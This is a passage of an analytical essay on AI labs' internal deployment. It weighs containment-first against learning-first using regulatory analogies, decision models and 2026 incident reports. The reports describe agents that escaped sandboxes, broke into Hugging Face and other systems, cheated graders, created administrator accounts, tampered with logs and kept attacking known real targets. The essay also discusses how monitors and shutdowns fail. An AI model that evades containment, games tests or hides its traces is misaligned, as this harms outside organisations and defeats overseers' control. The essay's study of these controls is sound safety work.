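| Dangerous pathogens and toxins | Registration with the health department, including a security check and plans for biosafety and incidents | Registered people and organisations only |
| New chemicals in research | The maker's own review of known health risks, and warnings to anyone exposed | Small quantities, for research alone |
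| New chemicals in test marketing | An exemption from the Environmental Protection Agency | A maximum quantity and number of recipients |
| New pesticides in trials | A permit from the same agency, drawing on earlier toxicity tests | The conditions of the permit |
| Experimental aircraft | A certificate from the aviation regulator | A stated purpose and area, away from dense population |
| Test reactors | Permits to build and to operate, with a safety analysis for each | Continuing inspections and incident reports |

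They consider aircraft and test reactors less like AI than the others, because accidents with them usually stay more local. But all six regimes let people work with things they do not fully understand, as long as limits are in place first. Engineers fly experimental aircraft, for example, to find out what they do not yet know about them.

Biologists had a similar argument about whether controls or learning should come first fifty years ago, when they learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and they chose to learn under containment. In 1974 leading researchers called for a voluntary halt to some of these experiments until an international conference could assess the risks. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* records that the conference, held the next year at Asilomar, California, adopted two principles, that containment should be part of an experiment's design and that its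 strength should match the estimated risk. Philippe Kourilsky, who attended, put the learning-first objection well when he asked how anyone could determine the reality "without experimenting…without taking a minimum of risk", as quoted in *Trust in Science*. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* reports that the conference expected the first risk estimates to be intuitive and to improve with knowledge.

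#### Where the comparison breaks down

David Manheim argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* that the differences between the two risks matter more than the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and have been studied intensively, while AI could do damage through computer systems, institutions or the economy. Biology also has established safety standards, and AI had almost none when he wrote. One reader replied that an analogy can only be judged by the particular point it is used to make. METR and Apollo use their analogy mainly to argue that containment should come before work, and the differences Manheim describes do not refute that.

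A biologist choosing containment for a known organism can usually look up the recommended level of protection. For a poorly understood one, the American biosafety manual advises erring on the side of caution, with measures such as better protective suits or more ventilation. *biosafety regulations bmbl and their relevance for ai*, a forum post on the manual, calls it unclear how an AI lab would apply that rule. Extra ventilation helps against almost any airborne germ, but an AI agent can search for a way around whatever barrier it meets.

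The work also has a different purpose. A virologist can learn a lot from a virus that never leaves its cabinet, but an AI company wants its agent to work on real code, and every limit on what the agent can reach makes it less useful. The agent's abilities are also partly unknown until someone uses it. Manheim himself says in the comments that nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it.

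The rules for chemical research, the lightest in the table, are tolerable because a small amount of a substance can usually do only limited harm. Model weights lack this protection because a thief needs only one copy. For an agent in use, the closest equivalent to a small quantity is a narrow set of permissions.

Nuclear comparisons have similar problems. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Critics object that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz thinks the comparison can still be useful, partly for showing what will not work. In one of the reviewed works, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies broke the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. He concludes that developers should not leave safety work until just before they achieve powerful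 AI, because rivals would be close behind, leaving little time for it.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear power as a better parallel than nuclear weapons, and applies it to internal deployment. It concludes from the 2011 Fukushima disaster that following predetermined safety procedures can become a superficial exercise that replaces attention to new risks, which is an awkward lesson for precaution-first labs. Engineers can also calculate much of a reactor's behaviour from known physics before they switch it on, whereas AI developers have no comparable theory of what a new model will do.

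### Controls that do not depend on foresight

People cannot write rules against behaviours they have not thought of. OpenAI's scanner for authentication tokens missed one that the model had split in two. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that safety cases, which are structured arguments that an activity is acceptably safe, cannot rule out unknown risks either, and that relying on them may create a false sense of safety.

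This objection partly applies to the procedure that Stix and colleagues recommend. A company team first tests a new model for dangerous abilities and for scheming. It then applies the safeguards that the company promised in advance for each result, and reports to a board of outside experts or government officials. The board decides whether staff may use the model, and if so, which staff and for what. The team switches on access only after that decision. The board might, for example, give security researchers full access and the sales team none. The company also works out a disaster plan with the government in case the other measures fail.

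This gate is demanding, but many of its safeguards take effect only if a test triggers them, and designers write tests for the problems they anticipate. When asked, GPT-5.2 could tell nearly all conventional tests from real use, and a scheming model would have good reason to behave well in a test it recognised.

A better answer to the objection is that some controls limit what a model can achieve, however it behaves, so they do not have to recognise bad behaviour. To write them, a lab mainly needs to understand its own computer systems, which it can study before the model exists.

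Limited permissions are the clearest case. An agent without access to the training systems cannot alter a training run, whether it is scheming, confused or obeying a dishonest employee. Stix and colleagues suggest separate networks, access tokens that expire, approval by more than one person, and a cap on how much critical code a model may write on its own. Such limits fail if the restrictions have a flaw, as OpenAI's sandbox did, so Delaney and colleagues consider arguments based on restricted access strongest when the lab regularly tries to get around its own restrictions.

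Logging also works without a prediction, because a complete record preserves evidence of things nobody was looking for. Adler says that labs should, at a minimum, log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs for signs of scheming, and follow up anything worrying. But an agent that can edit the log can hide what it did, so the lab has to store the log where the agent can't edit it.

The model's written reasoning may also be a poor guide to its intentions. Delaney and colleagues report at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their chains of thought, which can teach a model to leave suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning. The affected models included Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic was unsure how much the error had changed the final model's reasoning.

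A shutdown mechanism works regardless of what the model was doing, if someone notices a problem in time and every copy runs on machines the lab controls. Before use begins, the lab can decide who may order a shutdown, rehearse one, and check that stopping an agent also stops any other agents it has started.

Monitors that judge behaviour are harder to prepare because they need examples of what to catch, and staff have to adjust them as false alarms come in. METR's essay recommends, as a minimum, that labs test for dangerous abilities before "widespread internal usage", which seems to allow a small pilot first, where some of this learning could happen.

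Tight permissions also limit what a lab can learn from a pilot. An agent that has never had access to the training systems gives little evidence of how it would behave there, so the lab has to foresee the risks again each time it widens the agent's access. Delaney and colleagues expect containment to become less reliable as models grow more capable and labs build them into more critical systems. In the long run, they think, the most important arguments will be about whether a model is inclined to cause harm. Labs still find this inclination difficult to measure, because models sometimes pretend to be aligned.

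## How reversibility and the value of information affect the choice

The two sides disagree about how much damage a lab can undo, and about whether testing finds enough to justify a delay. Writers on technology and the environment worked on the same trade-off in the 1970s. Their ideas help turn the dispute into a question about quantities, most of which nobody yet knows.

### Three older arguments

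Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology is easy to control only while its effects are still unknown, which gives neither side straightforward support. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, think people cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work. His remedy, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), was to favour technologies whose mistakes people can correct. He suggested, for example, keeping several options open and building systems that still perform well when someone has made an error. He accepted that such flexibility usually requires giving something up. A lab could apply this by labelling all the code its agents write, so that staff can find and remove it later. This would make late control easier whether the lab puts learning or precaution first.

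Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974) both found that an irreversible choice has an extra disadvantage when better information is still on its way, because whoever makes it can no longer use that information. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wild area when the value of preserving it is uncertain. Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest.

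For example, suppose the road will prove to be worth either 10 more than the forest or 8 less, with equal chances, and the planners will know which in a year. The road is worth 1 more on average, so a planner who looks only at the average builds it now. A planner who waits will build only if the road proves to be worth more, which is worth 5 on average (half of 10). Waiting is therefore better as long as the year's delay reduces that value by less than 4. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

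The extra cost disappears if the planners could replant the forest for free, or if they will learn nothing new over the next year. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but it can also fail when people strongly prefer a steady flow of benefits over time.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* that taking risks usually makes life safer, because people learn from small errors how to recover from larger ones. He mocked the alternative as "trial without error", the title of a letter he wrote days after the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. In it, he denied that the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All".

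Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous* describes the society Wildavsky had in mind as one in which very large numbers of people take small risks with the unknown, and the rest learn from those who come to harm. A lab is less well protected because thousands of its agents may be copies of the same AI model and share the same fault. Wildavsky also agreed that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance, so he differs from Arrow, Fisher and Henry mostly on how often mistakes are small and how soon somebody notices them.

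### A worked model

A simple calculation can combine these considerations. A lab has finished training an AI model and must decide whether staff should start using it today or after some days of testing. The calculation needs six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the AI model has a serious hidden fault
- *t*, the chance that testing finds the fault
- *u*, the chance that use reveals the fault before it does harm
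- *L*, the loss if it does harm
- *b*, the benefit of one day's use
- *T*, the number of days of testing

If staff start today, the expected loss is *p* × (1 − *u*) × *L*, since there must be a fault and use must fail to reveal it in time. Testing removes a share *t* of that loss, assuming that the lab can fix whatever it finds without further loss. In exchange, the lab gives up *b* for each day of testing. Testing first is better when

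*p* × *t* × (1 − *u*) × *L* > *b* × *T*

The numbers in the table are illustrative, with *p* = 0.1 and *b* = 1 throughout. Because *b* is 1, *L* is measured in days of benefit, so a loss of 1,000 would cancel the gains from 1,000 days of use.

| Case | *t* | *u* | *L* | Longest test that pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 6 days |
| Larger loss | 0.3 | 0.8 | 10,000 | 60 days |
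| Weaker test | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 1 day |
| Staff notice fewer faults | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1,000 | 18 days |
| Staff and testers both find fewer faults | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1,000 | 6 days |

Reversibility affects the choice mainly by changing *L*. If an agent can only damage files that have backups, *L* is small and even a good test is hardly worth a day's delay. If it could corrupt the training of the next AI model, *L* may be large enough to justify a delay of months.

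#### What a wait is worth

Delaying deployment is only as valuable as what the lab finds during the delay. If the AI model sits idle for six days, *t* is zero and the lab loses six days of use without learning anything.

Testing also tends to find less as it goes on. Suppose the 0.3 chance of finding the fault in the starting case is spread over five days of testing, with chances of 0.15, 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01 on successive days. The full five days prevent an expected loss of 6 and cost 5, so the programme as a whole is worth running. But the third day prevents an expected loss of only 0.8 and costs 1, so the lab should stop after the second. The figures in the table are therefore upper limits on how long to test, and the best length may be much shorter.

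The formula assumes that testing and use find faults independently, which is doubtful. If testers find only the faults that staff would have noticed anyway, the test is worth nothing, even if *t* is 0.3. If they concentrate on faults that staff would miss, the limit in the starting case rises from 6 days to as many as 20. A lab with little time should therefore use it to look for faults such as subtle sabotage of training data, and rely on the pilot to find failures that any user would report.

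Learning from use is also worth less when people have trouble seeing what an AI model is doing. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, describes how AI systems may become harder to audit and monitor. If only *u* falls, from 0.8 to 0.4, the longest worthwhile test triples from 6 days to 18. But testers have to observe the model too. If *t* also falls, to 0.1, the limit returns to 6 days, and the expected loss remaining after testing is 54, compared with 14 before either fell. Changing the order of testing and use does little about this risk. The lab would do better to reduce *L* by restricting what the model can reach, or not to use the model.

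#### When the lab bears only part of the loss

A lab loses all of *b* when it waits, but outsiders may suffer much of *L*. If the lab would bear a quarter of the loss in the starting case, it will test for at most 1.5 days, although up to 6 would be worthwhile if everyone's losses counted. If it also believes a fault is half as likely as it is, the limit falls to 0.75 days. The lab has more reason to test for faults that mainly hurt it, such as a leak of its own trade secrets.

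Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study both errors in a model of public release where developers ignore harm to outsiders and are more optimistic than the rest of society. They show that the standard economic remedy, a tax equal to the harm, generally fails here because the regulator cannot observe the developer's beliefs and so cannot predict its response. They propose that the regulator either allow immediate release or require a trial with a limited number of users and use its results to decide whether to allow wider release. Applied inside a company, this would mean staged access, with someone other than the developer deciding on each step.

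### Using a little at a time

The formula treats use as all or nothing, but a lab can give a new AI model to just ten people. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models partial adoption over two periods. A planner first chooses what share *x* of full adoption to allow. If the technology is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out by the second period is also *x*, so wider use brings faster learning.

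The result is clearest when the expected benefit and harm of use exactly balance, so that information is the only reason to start. The share adopted at the start, *x*, is also the chance of discovering the harm. If the planner can reverse adoption, the value of starting is proportional to *x*, and full adoption is best. If the planner cannot, the value is proportional to *x* × (1 − *x*), because only the remaining 1 − *x* can still be held back after the harm is discovered. That value is greatest at one half and falls to zero at full adoption, where the planner would discover the harm but have nothing left to hold back.

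Gans built this model partly in reply to Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), which found that society should adopt a risky technology gradually. Gans traces the disagreement to one assumption about how information arrives. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology, which favours waiting. In Gans's model, it arrives only through use, which favours starting, at least when people can reverse the adoption. AI labs learn in both ways. OpenAI's replay of its employees' coding sessions gave warnings about a new model before any employee had used it, but some of the worst behaviour of OpenAI's long-running model appeared only on real systems.

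Gans's assumption that learning rises in proportion to use probably understates how much a pilot can teach. Guerreiro and colleagues assume instead that the developer learns more from each early user than from each later one. In one version of their formula, a quarter of the users needed to be certain of getting an answer gives a one-half chance of getting it. If something like this holds inside a lab, a small pilot would provide much of the information at much less risk.

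### Unknown probabilities

Nobody knows *p*, *t* or *u* for a new AI model, and values that aren't absurd can justify very different amounts of testing. With *L* at 1,000, an optimist might choose *p* = 0.02, *t* = 0.1 and *u* = 0.95, and conclude that testing is worth about two and a half hours. A pessimist who chose *p* = 0.2, *t* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.5 would test for up to 50 days.

A lab could narrow part of this range by planting known faults in a model, then counting how many its testers find and how many its staff notice in a pilot. This would give rough values for *t* and *u*, but only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. The lab has no similar way to estimate *p* for a kind of model that has never existed.

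The size of the loss causes more trouble, because one extreme case can account for almost all of the average. Suppose *L* is 1,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and 1,000,000 in the last. The average is then nearly 11,000, and the longest worthwhile test in the starting case rises from 6 days to 66. Someone who takes a small chance of catastrophe seriously can therefore justify a very long wait. Wildavsky would have objected that the same reasoning can forbid almost any trial. The best answer within the formula is that even an enormous *L* justifies waiting only if the lab has a real chance of finding the fault in that time.

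Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a different kind of ignorance, in which a regulator doesn't know what a firm knows or what motivates it. The firm learns both by scaling up a technology and by waiting, and it may know more than the regulator or care less about harm. They prove that the best worst-case result comes from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up at each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. A firm that goes slower than the cap keeps the chance to react to bad news, which also benefits society. The nearest equivalent inside a lab is staged access with a ceiling at every step. But the regulator sets the cap using its own estimate of the danger, so the rule protects against the firm's unknown knowledge and motives but not against errors in that estimate.

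### Harm that builds up slowly

The formula also assumes a single harmful event, whereas some harm accumulates across many uses. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that frontier companies now acknowledge running tens of thousands of agents internally at any time. Suppose 20,000 agents each complete ten coding tasks a day, and one task in 10,000 introduces a small security flaw. The agents would then introduce 20 flaws a day, or 600 in a month, and a reviewer who sees any one of them may reasonably take it for an ordinary mistake.

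The formula can account for this if the loss depends on how long the fault goes unnoticed. In the starting case, (1 − *u*) × *L* is 200. A fault that causes a loss of 5 a day and goes unnoticed for 40 days also causes a loss of 200, so it justifies the same 6 days of testing. A lab that counts flaws across 200,000 tasks a day can notice such a fault sooner, because it can detect a rate that no individual reviewer would see. This favours learning from use, provided that the lab does count flaws and can recognise them.

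However, stopping the agents may not end the harm, because the flaws stay in the code until somebody removes them, and other software may depend on that code by then. This is a small-scale example of Collingridge's dilemma, since the longer the lab watches the agents, the better it understands the problem but the more it has to repair.

### Rivals

Competitors can gain on a lab while it tests. If this adds 2 units to the lab's loss from each day of delay, the total daily loss rises from 1 unit to 3, and the longest worthwhile test in the starting case falls from 6 days to 2. But much of that extra loss may fall on the lab and not on society. When a customer goes to a competitor, society loses little if the competitor's product is as good and as safe, but it loses more if the competitor is more reckless.

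A short test also uses up little of a long lead. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. Six days is between 2.5% and 5% of that. Individual companies may be much closer together, and a lab that tests every new version pays the cost repeatedly. (Gan and Gans are different economists.)

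Gan's models concern the speed of AI development as a whole, of which the decision to use one AI model internally is only a small part, but they support the point that time alone gives no protection. In the scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, safety research must cut the danger of the final AI model by a factor of about 57 to meet a limit on monthly risk. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, this takes at least 17.2 months with all of the lab's computing power. Development may last at most 30 months before a rival could catch up. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed (17.2 divided by 30), no policy can meet both limits. Nobody has measured this productivity, so a regulator would have to set the limits without knowing it.

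Knowledge gained early also protects more later models, a benefit the worked formula omits because it covers one AI model at a time. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that a lab diverting computing power from customers to safety research should generally divert more of it early on. In the main scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any advance in capability. A lab that learns to detect one kind of fault can likewise reuse the test on every later model, so the first such test may be worth running for longer than the formula would give.

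Competition has a much larger effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which models three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab wants the commercial prize for arriving early and considers only its own share of the danger. They take 18 months. If all three followed a common pace that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. When only one lab slows down, the others slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

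These figures are illustrative. The 75% is a judgement from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan set how strongly labs compete so that racing labs would move at the assumed speed. The finding that competition explains most of the rush therefore depends heavily on that assumed speed. Slowing down also does not always help. If the danger comes only from having an AI model in use and stays the same each month, going slower means more months of exposure. Safety research has to reduce the danger fast enough to make up for the extra months.

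In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful about restraint without a common rule. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer in their interest, and each can gain by keeping pace with safety knowledge. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

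Secrecy makes such restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide a new capability until they deploy it, and find that a longer delay makes cheating more attractive, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. They assume a hidden capability brings neither profit nor risk until deployment. Internal use at a real lab can bring both immediately, since a secret model may speed up the lab's research and endanger outsiders. A lab tempted to race in secret would gain some of the reward earlier, and its rival would be exposed to the danger without knowing there was anything to respond to.

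## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded their limits before release

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI realised that the intruders were probably its own agents. This was the most serious of several cases in 2026 in which agents exceeded their limits while a lab was still training or testing them. The cases give some evidence on whether earlier controls or closer observation would have helped, although none of the main ones began with an employee using a model for ordinary work.

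### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. In its August technical report, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to the unreleased model, a prototype trained to persist at tasks and to work with other agents. Only a few staff used the prototype, for research.

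OpenAI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it ran the test without many of the safeguards on its released products. It made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks. It also left out the filters that block dangerous requests, the system prompts that tell a model to stay within bounds, and the automatic review of risky actions. OpenAI relied mainly on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other.

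On 8 July some agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a software service that the sandbox depended on. They were looking for the test's answers and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials, and copied four private code repositories and some private data.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the models' behaviour. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and that 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

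On 9 July, before breaking into Hugging Face, the agents took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal says that its own platform remained secure. OpenAI also found that the agents had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services.

Most of this started with tasks the agents could not do. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They kept going on the assumption that the grader would also check how they had found the answer, but OpenAI's version of the grader did not.

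#### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. These agents were in training.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the software service, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They closed the known holes, and tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day.
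- On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems led to the investigation that uncovered the break-in.

OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face almost eight weeks after the first of these warnings. The agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts the agents had created.

The right controls, applied earlier, would probably have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had tested its sandbox beforehand, but the sandbox failed because of flaws nobody knew about. Software that checks a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour would have been more likely to stop it. OpenAI was already using such monitoring on many training runs and most of its employees' coding sessions, but not on this test. The company says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted security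 staff more than a day before the breach.

That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the staff who received one let the test continue. In another experiment after the incident, OpenAI gave the models ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software, and their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold in some cases.

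OpenAI's staff saw the message board six weeks before the break-in, but the people who led the response on 5 July did not understand its significance. This is awkward for the learning-first order, because observation revealed the behaviour but did not prevent the break-in. A pilot with employees could hardly have revealed it sooner, since it appeared during training. The repairs of 5 and 6 July also show a limit of learning from failures one at a time. OpenAI fixed the routes it had found, but the agents kept trying to get out and soon found others.

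OpenAI was also slow to disclose another incident. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year through a similar sequence of events, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks.

#### What OpenAI changed

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. It has since isolated its research systems more strictly. It also now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

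OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks from late July. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). It had separately rated Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the attack, as a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its safety framework required a pause at that level. The pause therefore resulted at least partly from a rule that OpenAI had written in advance.

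### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the six capture-the-flag runs described earlier. Anthropic began reading transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By 24 July it had identified all three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

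A different model was responsible for each incident:

| Model | What it did | Harm | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised this in all four runs and carried on |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public code library for about an hour | The software ran on 15 real systems, and a security company lost credentials | Considered the possibility, then talked itself out of it |
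| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach the intended one | Broke into one company's application | Stopped, but only after breaking in |

Anthropic ran these tests without its usual safeguards to measure what the underlying models could do. It acknowledges that this is safe only if the tests are properly contained, and says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what these models did.

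This is the clearest case for setting controls first. Anyone could have discovered that the test machines could reach the internet by trying to open a web page from one of them, without knowing anything about the models. Anthropic lists a check of all internet access among the measures that could have prevented the incidents, and thinks that watching the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Letting employees use the models for office work would not have revealed it, because the fault was in a test environment run with an outside company, Irregular.

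Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told that everything around them was simulated. This is convincing for the start of each run, but less so for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic itself also says that Mythos 5 went further than it should have. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic rightly warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

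Anthropic said it would monitor test transcripts continuously and examine its suppliers' work more rigorously. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company later also paused some advanced training.

### OpenAI's second escape and pause

On 20 September another OpenAI agent reached the internet. It was a research model being trained with reinforcement learning, and its task was to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. OpenAI had given it a search tool but no permission to use the live internet. When the tool did not produce the answer, the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to question a public chatbot.

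The known harm was slight, but this time OpenAI's new safeguards were on. The company had announced them a month earlier, on 18 August. *OpenAI又停训了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes how they performed. The monitoring raised its most severe alert about 12 minutes after the chatbot's first reply, and a person was looking into it three minutes later. The system should then have ended the training run automatically but failed to, and staff were confused about whether the run had stopped. Someone shut it down by hand after two and a half hours.

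OpenAI then found that its monitoring had underrated the severity of some similar earlier attempts. Another monitoring system, which might have detected the unusual traffic, did not cover this training environment.

The controls that OpenAI had set in August made the escape much shorter but did not prevent it. In July, agents had been on the internet for 12 days before OpenAI began shutting down the test. Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of its incidents. In September, OpenAI's monitoring found the problem, but correction was slow. Under the 30-minute rule, staff should have paused the run within about 45 minutes of the chatbot's reply, but the pause took more than three times as long. More observation would have added little, but a rehearsal might well have revealed that the automatic shutdown did not work.

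#### How long the pause lasted

OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a company statement that training would not resume until OpenAI had confirmed the gap was closed and made further attempts to break its own defences. These conditions were a gate in the precaution-first sense. OpenAI also stopped running its most capable models entirely, according to Micah Carroll, who leads part of its safety work.

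On 23 October, OpenAI said that it had resumed training, with tighter security and no internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The pause lasted about four weeks, measured between the two announcements, which was twice as long as the first pause. OpenAI expects to have to pause again (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

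During the pause, OpenAI moved its training and tests into offline environments and had its strongest models attack the barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports findings from these attacks on escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks meant to be isolated. This is good evidence that a lab can find such gaps before it starts training, although OpenAI took these steps only after two escapes.

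### The number of smaller incidents

Nobody has published a reliable total of incidents beyond the main cases. Kahn reports that OpenAI acknowledged dozens more incidents between July and late September in which agents under test took unauthorised actions online. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia. In others, agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. OpenAI's August statement that customer data had not been affected applied only to the Hugging Face incident.

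The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI describes two actions that GPT-5.6 Sol took in the institute's tests. The institute gave the agents internet access without explicitly saying what they could use it for, which it considers a possible cause of the actions. In that case, setting a clear rule first might have been enough to prevent them.

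These figures are hard to compare because an incident can involve one agent or hundreds, and a single agent can take several unsanctioned actions. The totals also grew quickly after July partly because the labs had started looking, so the increase is weak evidence that the behaviour became more common. Many of the incidents were minor. In the US government cases that Condon describes, the agents obtained only public information, though in one case they posted it elsewhere without being asked to.

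### The case against switching safeguards off

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, criticised the labs' practice at a briefing in Washington on 29 September. (Alan Chan is not METR's Lawrence Chan.) According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Chan said that models inside the labs have not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this was potentially a factor in some recent incidents, but did not name one. He also suspected that the tests labs publish before a release do not represent how they have used the model.

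Both companies' accounts support the main criticism, but the companies also had a reason to test without safeguards. If a model refuses a hacking task, or a filter blocks it, the lab learns how well the safeguard works but not what a thief could do with the model after removing the safeguard. A lab that underestimates what a thief could do may choose protections that are too weak.

However, that reason does not apply equally to every safeguard:

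| Safeguard | Effect on a test of maximum ability | OpenAI in July | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Can hide ability | Reduced | Kept |
| Filters that block dangerous requests | Can hide ability | Off | Off |
| Monitoring that alerts staff | Little, if the model does not react to it | Chain-of-thought monitors did not cover the test | Usual monitoring off |
| Isolation from the internet | None, if the task does not need it | On, but flawed | Missing by mistake |

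The reason applies to the first two safeguards in the table. It is much weaker for monitoring, which can run without interfering with the model. OpenAI implicitly accepts this in its new rule for tests. It had already built a session-long monitor after the limited internal use of its long-running model, but had not applied that lesson to its tests.

Instructions to stay within bounds are a harder case, because they may make a model try less hard. But a model that steals the answers also spoils the test, since ExploitGym is supposed to measure whether it can find and exploit a flaw itself. (The break-in did reveal something about the models' abilities. OpenAI took it as evidence that their hacking skills work on real systems.)

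Manning also said that the agents had tried to cover their tracks and alter their reasoning transcripts, which would make monitoring less useful. OpenAI agreed in its technical report that models sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or logs. It said that they were mostly trying to fool the automated graders, and that none of the attempts it observed changed the records that its graders and monitors saw. But OpenAI may have missed some attempts, because Chan warned that the AI tools used to review the agents' records were "super, super unreliable".

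### Testing needs controls of its own

These incidents are a problem for precaution-first deployment because they happened during the work it requires before staff use a model. Delaying staff use until testing was complete would not have protected Hugging Face. More testing might even have increased the danger by running more agents for longer with fewer safeguards.

The worked model in the previous section counted only the days of use lost to a test, but it should also include the harm the test may do. In the starting case, the five-day test prevents an expected loss of 6 and causes a loss of 5. If the test also has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 200, the expected loss it causes rises to 7, and the lab would do better to skip it. But then the lab wouldn't learn what the model can do, so it makes more sense to contain the test better.

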